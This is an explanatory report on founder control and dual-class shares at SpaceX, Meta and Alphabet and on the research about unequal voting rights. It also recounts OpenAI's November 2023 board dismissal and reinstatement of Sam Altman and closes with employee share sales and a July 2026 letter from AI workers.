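A change in federal policy made the arbitration clause possible. The SEC had long discouraged such clauses by holding up the stock offerings of companies that wanted them. In September 2025 it announced that a clause requiring investors to arbitrate would no longer affect its decision on whether to let an offering proceed. SpaceX was the first major company to use the new policy in a listing, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Delaware, however, required companies in 2025 to leave investors at least one court in the state for such claims, so SpaceX would have had trouble using its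 clause there.

### Objections before the listing

Public pension funds wrote to SpaceX in May 2026 to object to Musk's voting power, his protection from removal and the limits on lawsuits. They called the result an "insulation of accountability unheard of" at any other large American company. They also criticized SpaceX's plan to use the stock exchange's exemptions for controlled companies.

SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, warned investors about SpaceX's valuation, transparency and governance, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*. On June 9 the Council of Institutional Investors (CII), a group of pension funds and other large investors, wrote to SpaceX to repeat its long-standing position that investors should have votes in proportion to their holdings (CII 2026). Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over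 'Troubling' Risks* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the offering until it had done more to protect investors, and complained of "troubling gaps" in the company's books.

SpaceX argued that its dispute rules would make courts apply Texas law more consistently. It also said its takeover defenses would push a bidder to negotiate with the board, which might get shareholders better terms. The consistency argument supports using a single court, but it doesn't support banning class actions. If a thousand investors bring separate cases over the same statement, different judges or arbitrators may reach different conclusions, while a class action would settle the question once. SpaceX acknowledged that its rules might discourage lawsuits and make them more expensive.

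The critics did not stop or delay the listing. The amended prospectus of June 3 still contained the terms that the pension funds had opposed in May. SpaceX confirmed its planned price of $135 on June 11, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and the shares rose 19% on their first day. Buyers may have disliked the terms but still thought the business was worth the price. The critics had no votes to use before the listing, and too few investors refused to buy to force SpaceX to compromise.

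Lawyers expect investors to challenge the dispute rules in court, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. By early December 2026 no court appeared to have ruled on them. The weakest may be the rule about claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the federal law behind most investor fraud suits, because that law gives federal courts exclusive authority over such claims. SpaceX says investors can waive that requirement and that buying its shares counts as consent, but it admits its position is untested.

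### Why index funds buy anyway

Before a company goes public, investors can punish it for its terms mainly by refusing to buy its shares. Index funds can't easily refuse once the company joins the index they track. If these funds own 20% of the freely traded shares of every other company in the index, they need to buy about 20% of the new member's too. Of the shares SpaceX sold in its offering, 20% would be 111 million, worth $15 billion at the offering price. The purchase depends on the company's size and the index's rules, even if the fund managers dislike the charter.

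If a company has to wait a year to join an index, it must attract enough willing buyers in the meantime, and index funds can see several financial reports before they invest. If it can join after a few weeks, other investors know that the funds will soon have to buy and can bid up the price first. But if a huge company's shares rise during a longer wait, index investors miss the gain and then pay more.

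Index providers have repeatedly considered whether to keep out companies with unequal votes. The issue became urgent in 2017, when Snap, the owner of Snapchat, sold the public shares with no votes at all. The main providers chose different policies:

- S&P barred new companies with several share classes from the S&P 500 in 2017 but dropped the ban in 2023. Alphabet and Facebook were already members and could stay.
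- FTSE Russell required public shareholders to have more than 5% of a company's votes. The shares in SpaceX's offering carried less than 1%, so a company like it could pass only if earlier investors' shares also counted as public.
- MSCI considered giving such companies less weight but decided in 2018 to leave its main indexes alone. It created a separate index for investors who care about voting rights.

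Since a rule change in 2026, a company can join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days if it is big enough to rank among the index's 40 largest. The rule has no test for voting rights. Nasdaq competes with the New York Stock Exchange for listings, so it had a commercial reason to offer quick entry to a company as large as SpaceX. The S&P 500 has traditionally required a year of trading and positive earnings. An earnings test can keep a company out for longer than a waiting period, and SpaceX told investors in June that it couldn't predict when it would be profitable again.

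### The merger that Tesla and SpaceX couldn't agree on

In October 2026 Musk said that combining SpaceX and Tesla would be a "good idea." Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that in the same week both companies disclosed they had set up special committees of directors to consider closer ties. Musk had a financial incentive to favor SpaceX on price because he owned about 20% of Tesla and 40% to 46% of SpaceX. Each $1 billion that the terms shifted from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's would have made him $200 million to $260 million richer.

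Tesla's other shareholders also had a binding vote this time. According to *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026), the merger needed approval from holders of half of all Tesla shares, counting shares that weren't voted. If Musk voted his 20% in favor, he would still need about three-eighths of the remaining shares, whereas at SpaceX he could approve a deal alone.

Betz (2026) reported in *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* that the talks ended on December 7 because the committees couldn't agree on valuation and other terms. Both committees dissolved. Tesla's shares fell 8.7%, according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026), which put the combined company's value at about $3.4 trillion.

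The failure is good evidence that at least one committee refused terms the other wanted, since Musk had publicly favored a merger and both companies cited price as a reason for ending the talks. The binding vote probably strengthened Tesla's committee, because a price that looked too generous to SpaceX could have been voted down. It is less certain that Tesla's shareholders benefited, since the fall in the share price suggests that many investors had hoped for a deal, and Musk can propose another at any time.

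## What research says about unequal votes, and the remedies proposed

People who bought SpaceX stock in June 2026 got a stake in the company but almost no say in how Musk runs it. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about whether this is a good bargain for investors. Some think a founder needs secure control to carry out plans that outsiders can't yet judge. Others think such control lets the founder make bad decisions mostly at other people's expense.

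### The argument for founder control

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) argues that founders want control because investors might otherwise lose patience halfway through a project. In the paper, an "idiosyncratic vision" is a plan that the founder sincerely believes will earn above-market returns but can't prove to anyone else will do so. When a product is late, investors can't tell whether the founder is incompetent, unlucky or close to success. If investors have the votes, they may end the project or fire the founder. If the founder keeps control and turns out to be right, every shareholder profits in proportion to their stake.

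Their main example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first company wanted to sell cars immediately, and they shut it down after he insisted on perfecting the design. The investors in his second company replaced him after a similar dispute and renamed it Cadillac. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. Musk used much the same argument in 2025 to demand more votes at Tesla, saying he didn't "feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted" (quoted in Adams and Ferreira 2026, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*).

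Ford's story shows why founders value control, but it does not show that founders are usually right. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that Cadillac succeeded without Ford, selling the car he had designed. They also accept that dual-class shares leave investors badly exposed, because the founder has all the control but bears a smaller share of the losses. They prefer a controller who owns a large block of the equity as well as the votes.

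### How a small stake changes the founder's choices

*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2018) is mainly concerned with the size of that block. Shareholders in an ordinary company can replace a manager who owns little stock. They can't replace a majority owner, but that owner bears most of the losses from their own mistakes. A founder with 5% of the stock and most of the votes can't be voted out and bears only 5% of shareholders' losses.

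Suppose a decision would give the founder a private benefit worth B but reduce the company's value by L. A founder who owns a fraction a of the company loses aL on their shares, so they come out ahead whenever

L < B / a

If the private benefit is $100 million, a founder who owns 25% of the company gains from any decision that costs the company less than $400 million. For a founder who owns 5%, the limit is $2 billion. If a decision would cost the company $1 billion, the 25% founder's share of the loss would be $250 million, more than the benefit, so they would reject it. The 5% founder would lose only $50 million and end up $50 million ahead, while the other shareholders lost $950 million.

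Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of Meta, so for the same private benefit his limit is about $740 million. If he sold all the non-voting shares due in January 2027, his stake would fall below 7% and the limit would rise above $1.4 billion.

At a company as large as Meta, though, even a small stake is worth a lot. At $580 a share, a mistake that cost Meta 1% of its value would cost Zuckerberg about $2 billion, and few perks are worth that much. The formula is more worrying if a founder badly wants something money can't buy, such as being the first to build a very powerful AI, and it doesn't cover founders who make bad decisions in good faith.

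By the same arithmetic, founders have a reason to keep unequal votes that have stopped being useful. If equal votes would add $1 billion to a company's value, a founder with 5% of the equity would gain $50 million but might lose private benefits worth $100 million. *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) illustrates the danger with Sumner Redstone, who had built Viacom into a media empire. In 2016, when he was 93, a lawsuit by Viacom's former chief executive and a director alleged that he could no longer speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of the company's equity but could do nothing about it.

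One theory holds that unequal votes can make a founder easier to replace. With one vote per share, a buyer who wants control must buy a large block of stock from the founder. The founder knows more about what the stock is worth and may hold out for too high a price, so a deal that would benefit both sides fails. If control requires fewer shares, the buyer and founder have less to disagree about. Adams and Ferreira find this persuasive, though Ferreira helped develop the theory. They cite a study of 142 companies that switched to unequal votes between 1978 and 1998. About half had new owners by 2004, the same rate as at similar companies with equal votes. But the basic theory assumes that the founder gets no private benefit from control, and a founder who loves running the company may refuse any price.

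### What the main studies found

Older research mostly found that outside shareholders do worse when insiders have many votes and little equity. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies for 1995 to 2002. Insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity on average. Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets, was higher where insiders owned more equity and lower where they had more votes.

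Companies choose their own share structures, so the researchers tried to correct for this using facts from the time of listing, such as whether a company was named after a person. After the correction, the result for votes almost disappeared, while the result for equity mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt the correction, because a founder's name often means that the founder's family is still involved, which could affect the company's value directly. They also stress that the harm seems to come from low equity, not from extra votes. That is much less of a problem for Bebchuk and Kastiel, who take control as given in their formula and attribute the harm to the controller's small stake.

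Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked for the decisions behind the lower values. They studied 503 companies from the same list between 1995 and 2003 and divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the equity. When this ratio was one standard deviation higher, they found that:

- An extra dollar of the company's cash was worth 8 cents less to shareholders.
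- The chief executive's yearly pay was $1.05 million higher, compared with an average of $3.5 million.
- The company's stock return in the five days around the announcement of an acquisition was 1.04 percentage points lower.

For the acquisitions that investors disliked most, the predicted chance of cancellation was 9.3% at companies with the lowest ratios and 0.6% at those with the highest. Large increases in capital spending also added less value at companies with high ratios. This finding is the most relevant to AI data centers, but family and media companies dominated the sample, so it may not apply to today's technology companies.

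Newer research suggests that unequal votes do more harm as a company ages. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, studied American listings from 1980 to 2019. They paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class ones of similar size and profitability in the same industry. At the end of the listing year, average Tobin's q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14%. After controlling for other differences, they found that the premium lasted about six years and then became a discount of about 0.2.

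Only companies run by founders under 49 had the early premium. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity had widened, as Bebchuk and Kastiel would expect. In 2019, Kim and Michaely found a similar pattern among 920 companies, according to Adams and Ferreira. Share prices rose about 4.4% when mature companies announced a move to equal votes, but didn't rise when young companies did.

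Founders don't seem to use their votes to stay chief executive for unusually long. In a 2025 paper, Aran, Broughman and Pollman compared 79 dual-class companies backed by venture capital with similar single-class ones. Each year, about 7.0% of the dual-class companies and 7.6% of the others changed chief executives for reasons other than a takeover or delisting. Chief executives in both groups were about equally likely to lose their jobs over poor performance. Adams and Ferreira also found no clear difference in tenure among companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. But a founder can give up the job and keep control, as Page and Brin did at Alphabet, and studies of chief executives don't measure that.

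### Ritter's data on listings and returns

Unequal votes have become more common among companies going public in the United States, which one might not expect if they were very bad for investors. In 2025, 37 of the 90 companies that went public had dual-class shares, or 41.1%, up from 6.6% in 2000, according to Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 had them in 2025.

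Ritter also calculated average returns over the three years after listing for companies that went public between 1980 and 2024. The last column compares their returns with those of companies with a similar market value and ratio of book value to market value.

| Type of company | Number | Return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
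| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

Ritter told Hoffman that investors would demand a big discount on shares with weak votes if they "had gotten burned." That is a good explanation of why investors keep buying these shares, but not good evidence that unequal votes improve returns.

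Part of the difference in technology may come from timing. About 44% of the single-class technology companies went public between 1995 and 2000, around the dot-com bubble, compared with 26% of the dual-class ones. Nearly half of the dual-class companies went public between 2015 and 2024, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. Comparing returns with the whole market only partly corrects for this, because technology stocks fell much further than the market when the bubble burst. A few huge successes can also raise the average for a group of 309 companies.

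Returns also depend on the price an investor pays. If investors expect a founder to waste money, the shares start out cheaper and can still earn a normal return. Gompers and colleagues found no reliable difference between the stock returns of dual-class companies and the returns investors would normally expect, which suggests that share prices already reflected the structure.

### Why strong founders distort the comparison

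Founders can demand more control when investors are competing to fund them. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, private funding has grown so much that many companies now list mainly to let venture capitalists cash out. Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues (2021) found in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* that founder-controlled dual-class companies made up 18% of all listings from 2017 to 2019, and that founders' growing power to dictate terms explained most of the rise in dual-class listings. Software companies became more likely to go public under founder control after cloud computing made them cheaper to start.

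This makes it very hard to tell how unequal votes affect a company's value. Suppose that, with equal votes, each company with one of the best founders would be worth $12 billion and every other company $10 billion. Suppose also that unequal votes reduce a company's value by 5%, and that only the best founders can get them. Their companies will each be worth $11.4 billion, so researchers will find that dual-class companies are worth 14% more than the others, even though unequal votes reduced the value of each by $600 million. Pairing companies by industry and profit doesn't solve this problem, because accounts don't show how good a founder is.

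A law that changes every company's votes at once gives a better test. Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, when companies with these shares had recently made up half of the Brussels stock market. In 2025, Moortgat and colleagues found that share prices fell slightly at companies that had unequal votes from the start and rose at those that had adopted them later. Adams and Ferreira value this evidence but warn that the statistics may overstate its certainty, since the law affected all the companies at the same time. The findings also may not apply to AI developers, which are very different from Belgian companies of the 1930s.

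None of these studies measures harm to the public. Suppose an AI company earns an extra $500 million by skipping a month of safety testing and releasing a model earlier, but criminals use the model to steal $2 billion from other people. If the company doesn't have to pay for the damage, its value goes up, and researchers would count the decision as a success and a founder who refused to skip the tests as a worse manager. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, so a company's share price can't fully reflect a disaster that costs others more than the whole company is worth. These studies therefore can't show whether founder control of AI is good for society, even if they one day show whether it is good for investors.

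### Sunset clauses

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that unequal votes end after a fixed time, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller vote to extend them. The findings on company age support this, since the advantage that companies with unequal votes have at listing seems to disappear after about six years. A young founder would still have time to prove an idea.

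The deadline may come at a bad moment. Facebook listed in 2012, so a ten-year clause would have forced a vote in 2022, when Meta's share price was collapsing. Outside shareholders might have taken away Zuckerberg's control just before the shares recovered. Goshen and Hamdani worry about this kind of impatience. But the same vote might also have stopped spending that investors had good reason to dislike.

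A sunset can instead depend on an event, such as the founder's death, departure or sale of stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic's founders will lose their special voting share if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. An event clause avoids an arbitrary deadline, but founders can often prevent the event. Kim and Michaely found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had a sunset, but most depended on a sale or a minimum stake, so the controller could decide whether to trigger them. The two suggest using the founder's age or regular votes by the other shareholders.

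A minimum stake still limits the problem in Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula. If founders lost their extra votes below 10% of the equity, a $100 million private benefit could never outweigh a founder's share of a company loss above $1 billion. Under that rule, Zuckerberg couldn't keep control if he reduced his stake to 7%.

Shareholders can't add any of these clauses to Alphabet's, Meta's or SpaceX's charter without the founders' consent. New companies could include them, but Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder-controlled ones are much less likely to do so. Voluntary sunsets are therefore rarest where outside shareholders most need them, and only a law or a stock exchange rule could require them at all companies.

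### Disclosure of votes and voting power

Publishing vote results by share class would cost little, though boards could still ignore them. At Alphabet in 2026, it would have shown whether most Class A votes opposed the executive pay program. A bill from Representative Casten, whose office says about a quarter of public companies have unequal voting rights, would require such figures. An even better rule would also report the vote without insiders, since insiders can own ordinary shares and outsiders can own high-vote ones.

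Senators Ruben Gallego and Mike Rounds introduced a different bill in February 2026. The bill would require dual-class companies to disclose the number of shares and the percentage of votes held by each director, nominee, executive and holder of at least 5% of the votes, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego, Rounds Introduce Bill to Increase Transparency for Everyday Investors*. The Council of Institutional Investors supports it. The House passed its own version on July 23, 2025, according to Bill Sponsor's *Enhancing Multi-Class Share Disclosures Act* (2025). The Senate version went to the banking committee the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *Enhancing Multi-Class Share Disclosures Act* (2026) lists no later action.

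The Gallego and Rounds bill would make little difference at the big AI companies because Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX already publish their controllers' voting power. Investors would learn more if companies disclosed the smallest stake with which a founder could keep control, as Bebchuk and Kastiel propose. They calculated that Snap's two founders could each sell down to 1.4% of the company and still control it together. Snap didn't disclose this in its listing documents.

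### Exchange rules and Hong Kong's limits

A stock exchange can refuse to list a company whose terms it dislikes. Since 1994 the American exchanges have let companies list with unequal votes but barred them from later reducing existing shareholders' voting rights. The ban didn't stop Google from distributing non-voting shares in 2014, because every shareholder kept the votes they already had.

Stricter rules can lead companies to list elsewhere. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, listed in New York in 2014 because Hong Kong wouldn't accept its plans for founder control. Hoffman reports that Hong Kong, Singapore and London have since dropped their bans on unequal voting rights. Founders may also respond to a ban by selling less stock to the public or staying private, which leaves outsiders with less information about the company.

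Hong Kong adopted a compromise when it ended its ban on unequal voting rights in 2018. Chapter 8A of its listing rules capped high-vote shares at ten votes each and allowed only directors to hold them. These directors had to together own at least a tenth of the company when it listed. The extra votes ended if the holder died, left the board or sold the shares. Every share had one vote on changes to the company's constitution and on the election of independent directors.

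On Hong Kong's terms, Zuckerberg would have under 14% of the votes on Meta's independent directors instead of almost 61%, so outside shareholders could choose them without him. The terms would make less difference at SpaceX, where Musk owns about 42% of the equity, according to Adams and Ferreira. They also set no time limit, so a founder who stayed on the board and kept their shares could have extra votes for life.

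### Would shareholders make an AI company more careful?

Large investors have a good reason to want caution. McRitchie argued in his suit against Zuckerberg that they lose money on their other shares when one company harms the rest, while its founder loses little. According to *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025), a founder who is also chief executive may pursue "a costly, fanciful vision" that exposes the company to too much risk. Investors have already sold Meta shares because they disliked some of its AI spending. With equal votes, they could elect directors who would buy fewer chips, and Meta would probably develop AI more slowly.

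But investors can also be in a hurry, as Henry Ford's were. If a founder delays a model for more safety tests, outsiders can easily see a rival taking customers, but may find it hard to tell whether the tests are necessary or the project is in trouble. Hedge funds have a particular reason to favor big risks, since their managers' pay depends heavily on the profits they make. Even a cautious pension fund can afford to lose its whole investment in one company, so it may accept risks that a founder with everything at stake would refuse. A founder who wanted to hold back a dangerous model might need extra votes to keep their job.

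The voting record gives some support to the second view. In 2026, outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta cast most of their votes against every AI proposal, although most of the proposals asked only for reports or better oversight. Investors may have thought the proposals were badly designed, so their votes don't prove they want less safety. But they have objected much more strongly to the cost of AI than to its dangers. If they gained control of Meta, they would probably cut its budget before they tightened its safety rules, and the cuts could include safety research.

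## OpenAI in November 2023: a nonprofit board against staff and investors

OpenAI's founders gave investors no votes, to keep pressure for profit from determining how the company developed AI. A nonprofit's board controlled the company and could fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, without anyone else's approval. The board fired him on November 17, 2023. By the night of November 21, it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

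### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits everyone. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so they set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money.

Investors and employees became limited partners in the company, with a right to some of its profits but no vote on who ran it. The nonprofit's board decided that, and it also chose its own members. Under the terms OpenAI (2019) announced, all partners agreed that the company's duty to its charter, a statement of its mission, came before their returns. Only a minority of the directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions, such as payouts, where the partners' interests might conflict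 with the mission.

The company also limited what each partner could earn, and any excess went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, wasn't part of that round and that later investors had different caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated these caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were down to single-digit multiples.

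Suppose an investor puts in I dollars, with returns capped at c times that amount, and their share of the profits would be V dollars without the cap. They get V or cI, whichever is smaller, and the nonprofit gets the rest. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment in the first round, which would have to return $1 billion before the cap took effect. The table compares this with a fivefold cap on the same investment.

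| Return without a cap | Investor, 100× cap | Nonprofit, 100× cap | Investor, 5× cap | Nonprofit, 5× cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | $0 | $40 million | $0 |
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 | $50 million | $450 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $50 million | $2.95 billion |

Until investors reach the cap on their returns, they gain as much from growth as ordinary shareholders do, so the cap gave them little reason to be patient with a board that put the company's value at risk. A later rule change would have raised the caps by 20% a year from 2025, doubling them in about four years, but OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 ended them.

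### From the dismissal to the return

The nonprofit had nine directors at the start of 2023, but three left that year and nobody replaced them. The other six were:

- Altman
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University

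Four votes were enough to remove Altman only because the board had shrunk from nine members to six. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

Sutskever and the three independent directors signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday, November 16. The next day they announced that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI (2023)), but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman lost his place on the board and quit. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had neither a vote nor a board seat, so the directors didn't need its consent. It heard the news shortly before the public did.

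Some investors looked into suing the directors, but no suit followed. They would have had a weak case, because they had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their money.

OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right. Legally, the board had drastic options. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing.

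That weekend the directors discussed such a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles, and that Toner had seemed the most supportive director. Toner denies that she set up the call with Anthropic or that the other directors supported a merger, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

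According to texts described in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), Murati had the power to hire staff and used it to rehire Altman. But only the board could choose the chief executive. On Sunday night it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, and offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, so the staff could expect to continue their work there. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join the new group unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Field puts the final number of signatures above 750.

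Sutskever signed it too, and testified at the 2026 trial that he did so to save the company from destruction (Fortune (2026)). The three independent directors gave in on Tuesday night, even though they could still outvote him and neither the staff nor the investors could remove them.

The outgoing directors did get some concessions. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman didn't get their board seats back at first, and the new board ordered an investigation.

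### Why the board acted

Testimony in Musk's suit against OpenAI, which a jury decided in OpenAI's favor (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), suggests that the board removed Altman because the directors had stopped believing what he told them. The board's vague announcement had led people to guess at more dramatic reasons, such as a dangerous scientific breakthrough or a conflict between directors who wanted to slow AI down and a chief executive who wanted to sell it.

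Toner testified that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor, not on a single event (Robertson and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, 2026). McCauley said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever had given the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against each other. Most of its screenshots came from Murati. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

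Safety still mattered, because directors can't check whether a company is being careful if they can't rely on its chief executive. Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. According to Musk's lawyers, Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. McCauley expected the stakes for AI safety to rise and doubted that the board was really overseeing the company. But Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related."

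Parts of the case against Altman were poorly supported. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on secondhand information and that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He hadn't spoken to several people the memo named as witnesses, and he didn't remember the directors discussing whether to speak to them. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he hadn't tried to deceive the board (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

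WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

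### Why the board gave way

The directors misjudged how the staff would react. A newspaper reported in 2025 that Sutskever had expected them to cheer. He denied this under oath, but said he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

Murati could have helped the board explain itself, since her complaints were much of its case. Toner said Murati refused to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board made its decision look legitimate, and didn't tell her team that her complaints had contributed to it. According to Toner, Murati wanted to know which side would win and "didn't realize that she was the wind" (Field). Murati was the first to sign the staff letter, which criticized the board for replacing her.

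Early accounts often credited Microsoft with forcing Altman's return. Nadella denied demanding it and said he had wanted to stabilize OpenAI and had prepared to hire its staff if necessary (ABC7 News). In the texts, however, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a lineup of directors that D'Angelo proposed. Nadella therefore helped negotiate who would control a nonprofit in which Microsoft had no vote.

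Microsoft's job offer also made the walkout easier to organize. Without it, employees might have left one by one for different companies. Murati worried about this and asked Nadella to show support publicly so that researchers wouldn't leave for "Demis or Elon," meaning Google DeepMind and xAI.

The staff also had a lot of money at stake. A group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Employees had sold shares earlier in 2023 at a valuation of about $27 billion, according to Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. If the share price rose in line with the valuation, a stake worth $1 million in the earlier sale was worth about $3.2 million in November.

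Microsoft promised to match the pay of OpenAI employees who joined it, but a mass departure could still have made their OpenAI stakes nearly worthless. Most of those who signed the letter threatening to leave probably hoped they wouldn't have to. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or because their colleagues had, and the number of signatures can't show which motive mattered most.

### Was the structure to blame?

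When McCauley joined the board, she believed that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors." Most of the directors who fired the chief executive in November 2023 were gone within days, which on one reading proved her wrong. But OpenAI's structure did let them fire him, whereas Zuckerberg could replace any Meta directors who tried to fire him, and SpaceX's board can't remove Musk without the votes of Class B holders.

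The directors also made mistakes. Sutskever said they had rushed the process because they were inexperienced. They surprised the staff and then gave them almost no reason to accept the decision. Their secrecy beforehand is easier to defend, because Sutskever feared that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions, but that fear doesn't explain why they said so little afterward. Toner later said employees had wrongly believed they had to choose between Altman's immediate return and the end of the company.

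Even a well-prepared board would have been in trouble if most of the staff had still wanted to leave. OpenAI depended on a few hundred skilled people and on computers that Microsoft supplied. The directors could have shut the company down or perhaps merged it with Anthropic, but they couldn't make employees work for a chief executive they rejected. An ordinary company's board would have faced the same threat of mass resignations.

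This seems to best explain why the directors gave in while they still had the votes, but it doesn't show that nearly everyone was bound to turn against them. If Murati had backed the decision and the board had published its evidence, more of the staff might have stayed.

Having no financial stake probably made the independent directors more willing to act. It also left them isolated, because almost everyone else they dealt with stood to lose money. The directors might have had support from regulators and the public, but they had given them little reason to offer it.

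### What employees can still threaten

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees demanded Sam Altman's reinstatement, and Microsoft was ready to hire them together. Getting their way would also protect the value of their stakes. People who want an AI company to be more careful rarely have all these advantages.

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of very capable AI. OpenAI disbanded it in 2024, along with a team that worked on keeping AI under human control. Campbell testified that OpenAI's mission would be hard to achieve without this work. She could have moved to another job at OpenAI but left, and OpenAI did not restore the team.

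Share sales have since made many employees rich:

- In December 2024, the Japanese investment group SoftBank arranged to buy shares from about 400 current and former OpenAI employees, who could sell up to $10 million each (Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*).
- In October 2025, more than 600 sold $6.6 billion of stock, an average of up to $11 million each. The limit was $30 million, and about 75 of them reached it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*.
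- By June 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion (Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*).

These sales can make it easier for employees to protest. Suppose an employee has $20 million of stock, and a safety protest would delay a product and reduce the company's value by 30%. The employee would lose $6 million. If they had already sold half their stock, they would lose $3 million, and they would have $10 million before tax to live on if they lost their job.

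Newer employees don't have this cushion, since OpenAI let people sell only shares they had held for at least two years. Many who sell still have a large stake, and quitting doesn't end their interest in the share price. Sutskever left in 2024, but his stake was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Employees therefore have a financial reason to resist a board that threatens the company's value, as they did in 2023, and to hesitate to demand anything that would lower it.

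### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). MLex puts the number of signers above 1,200. They worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and some were senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

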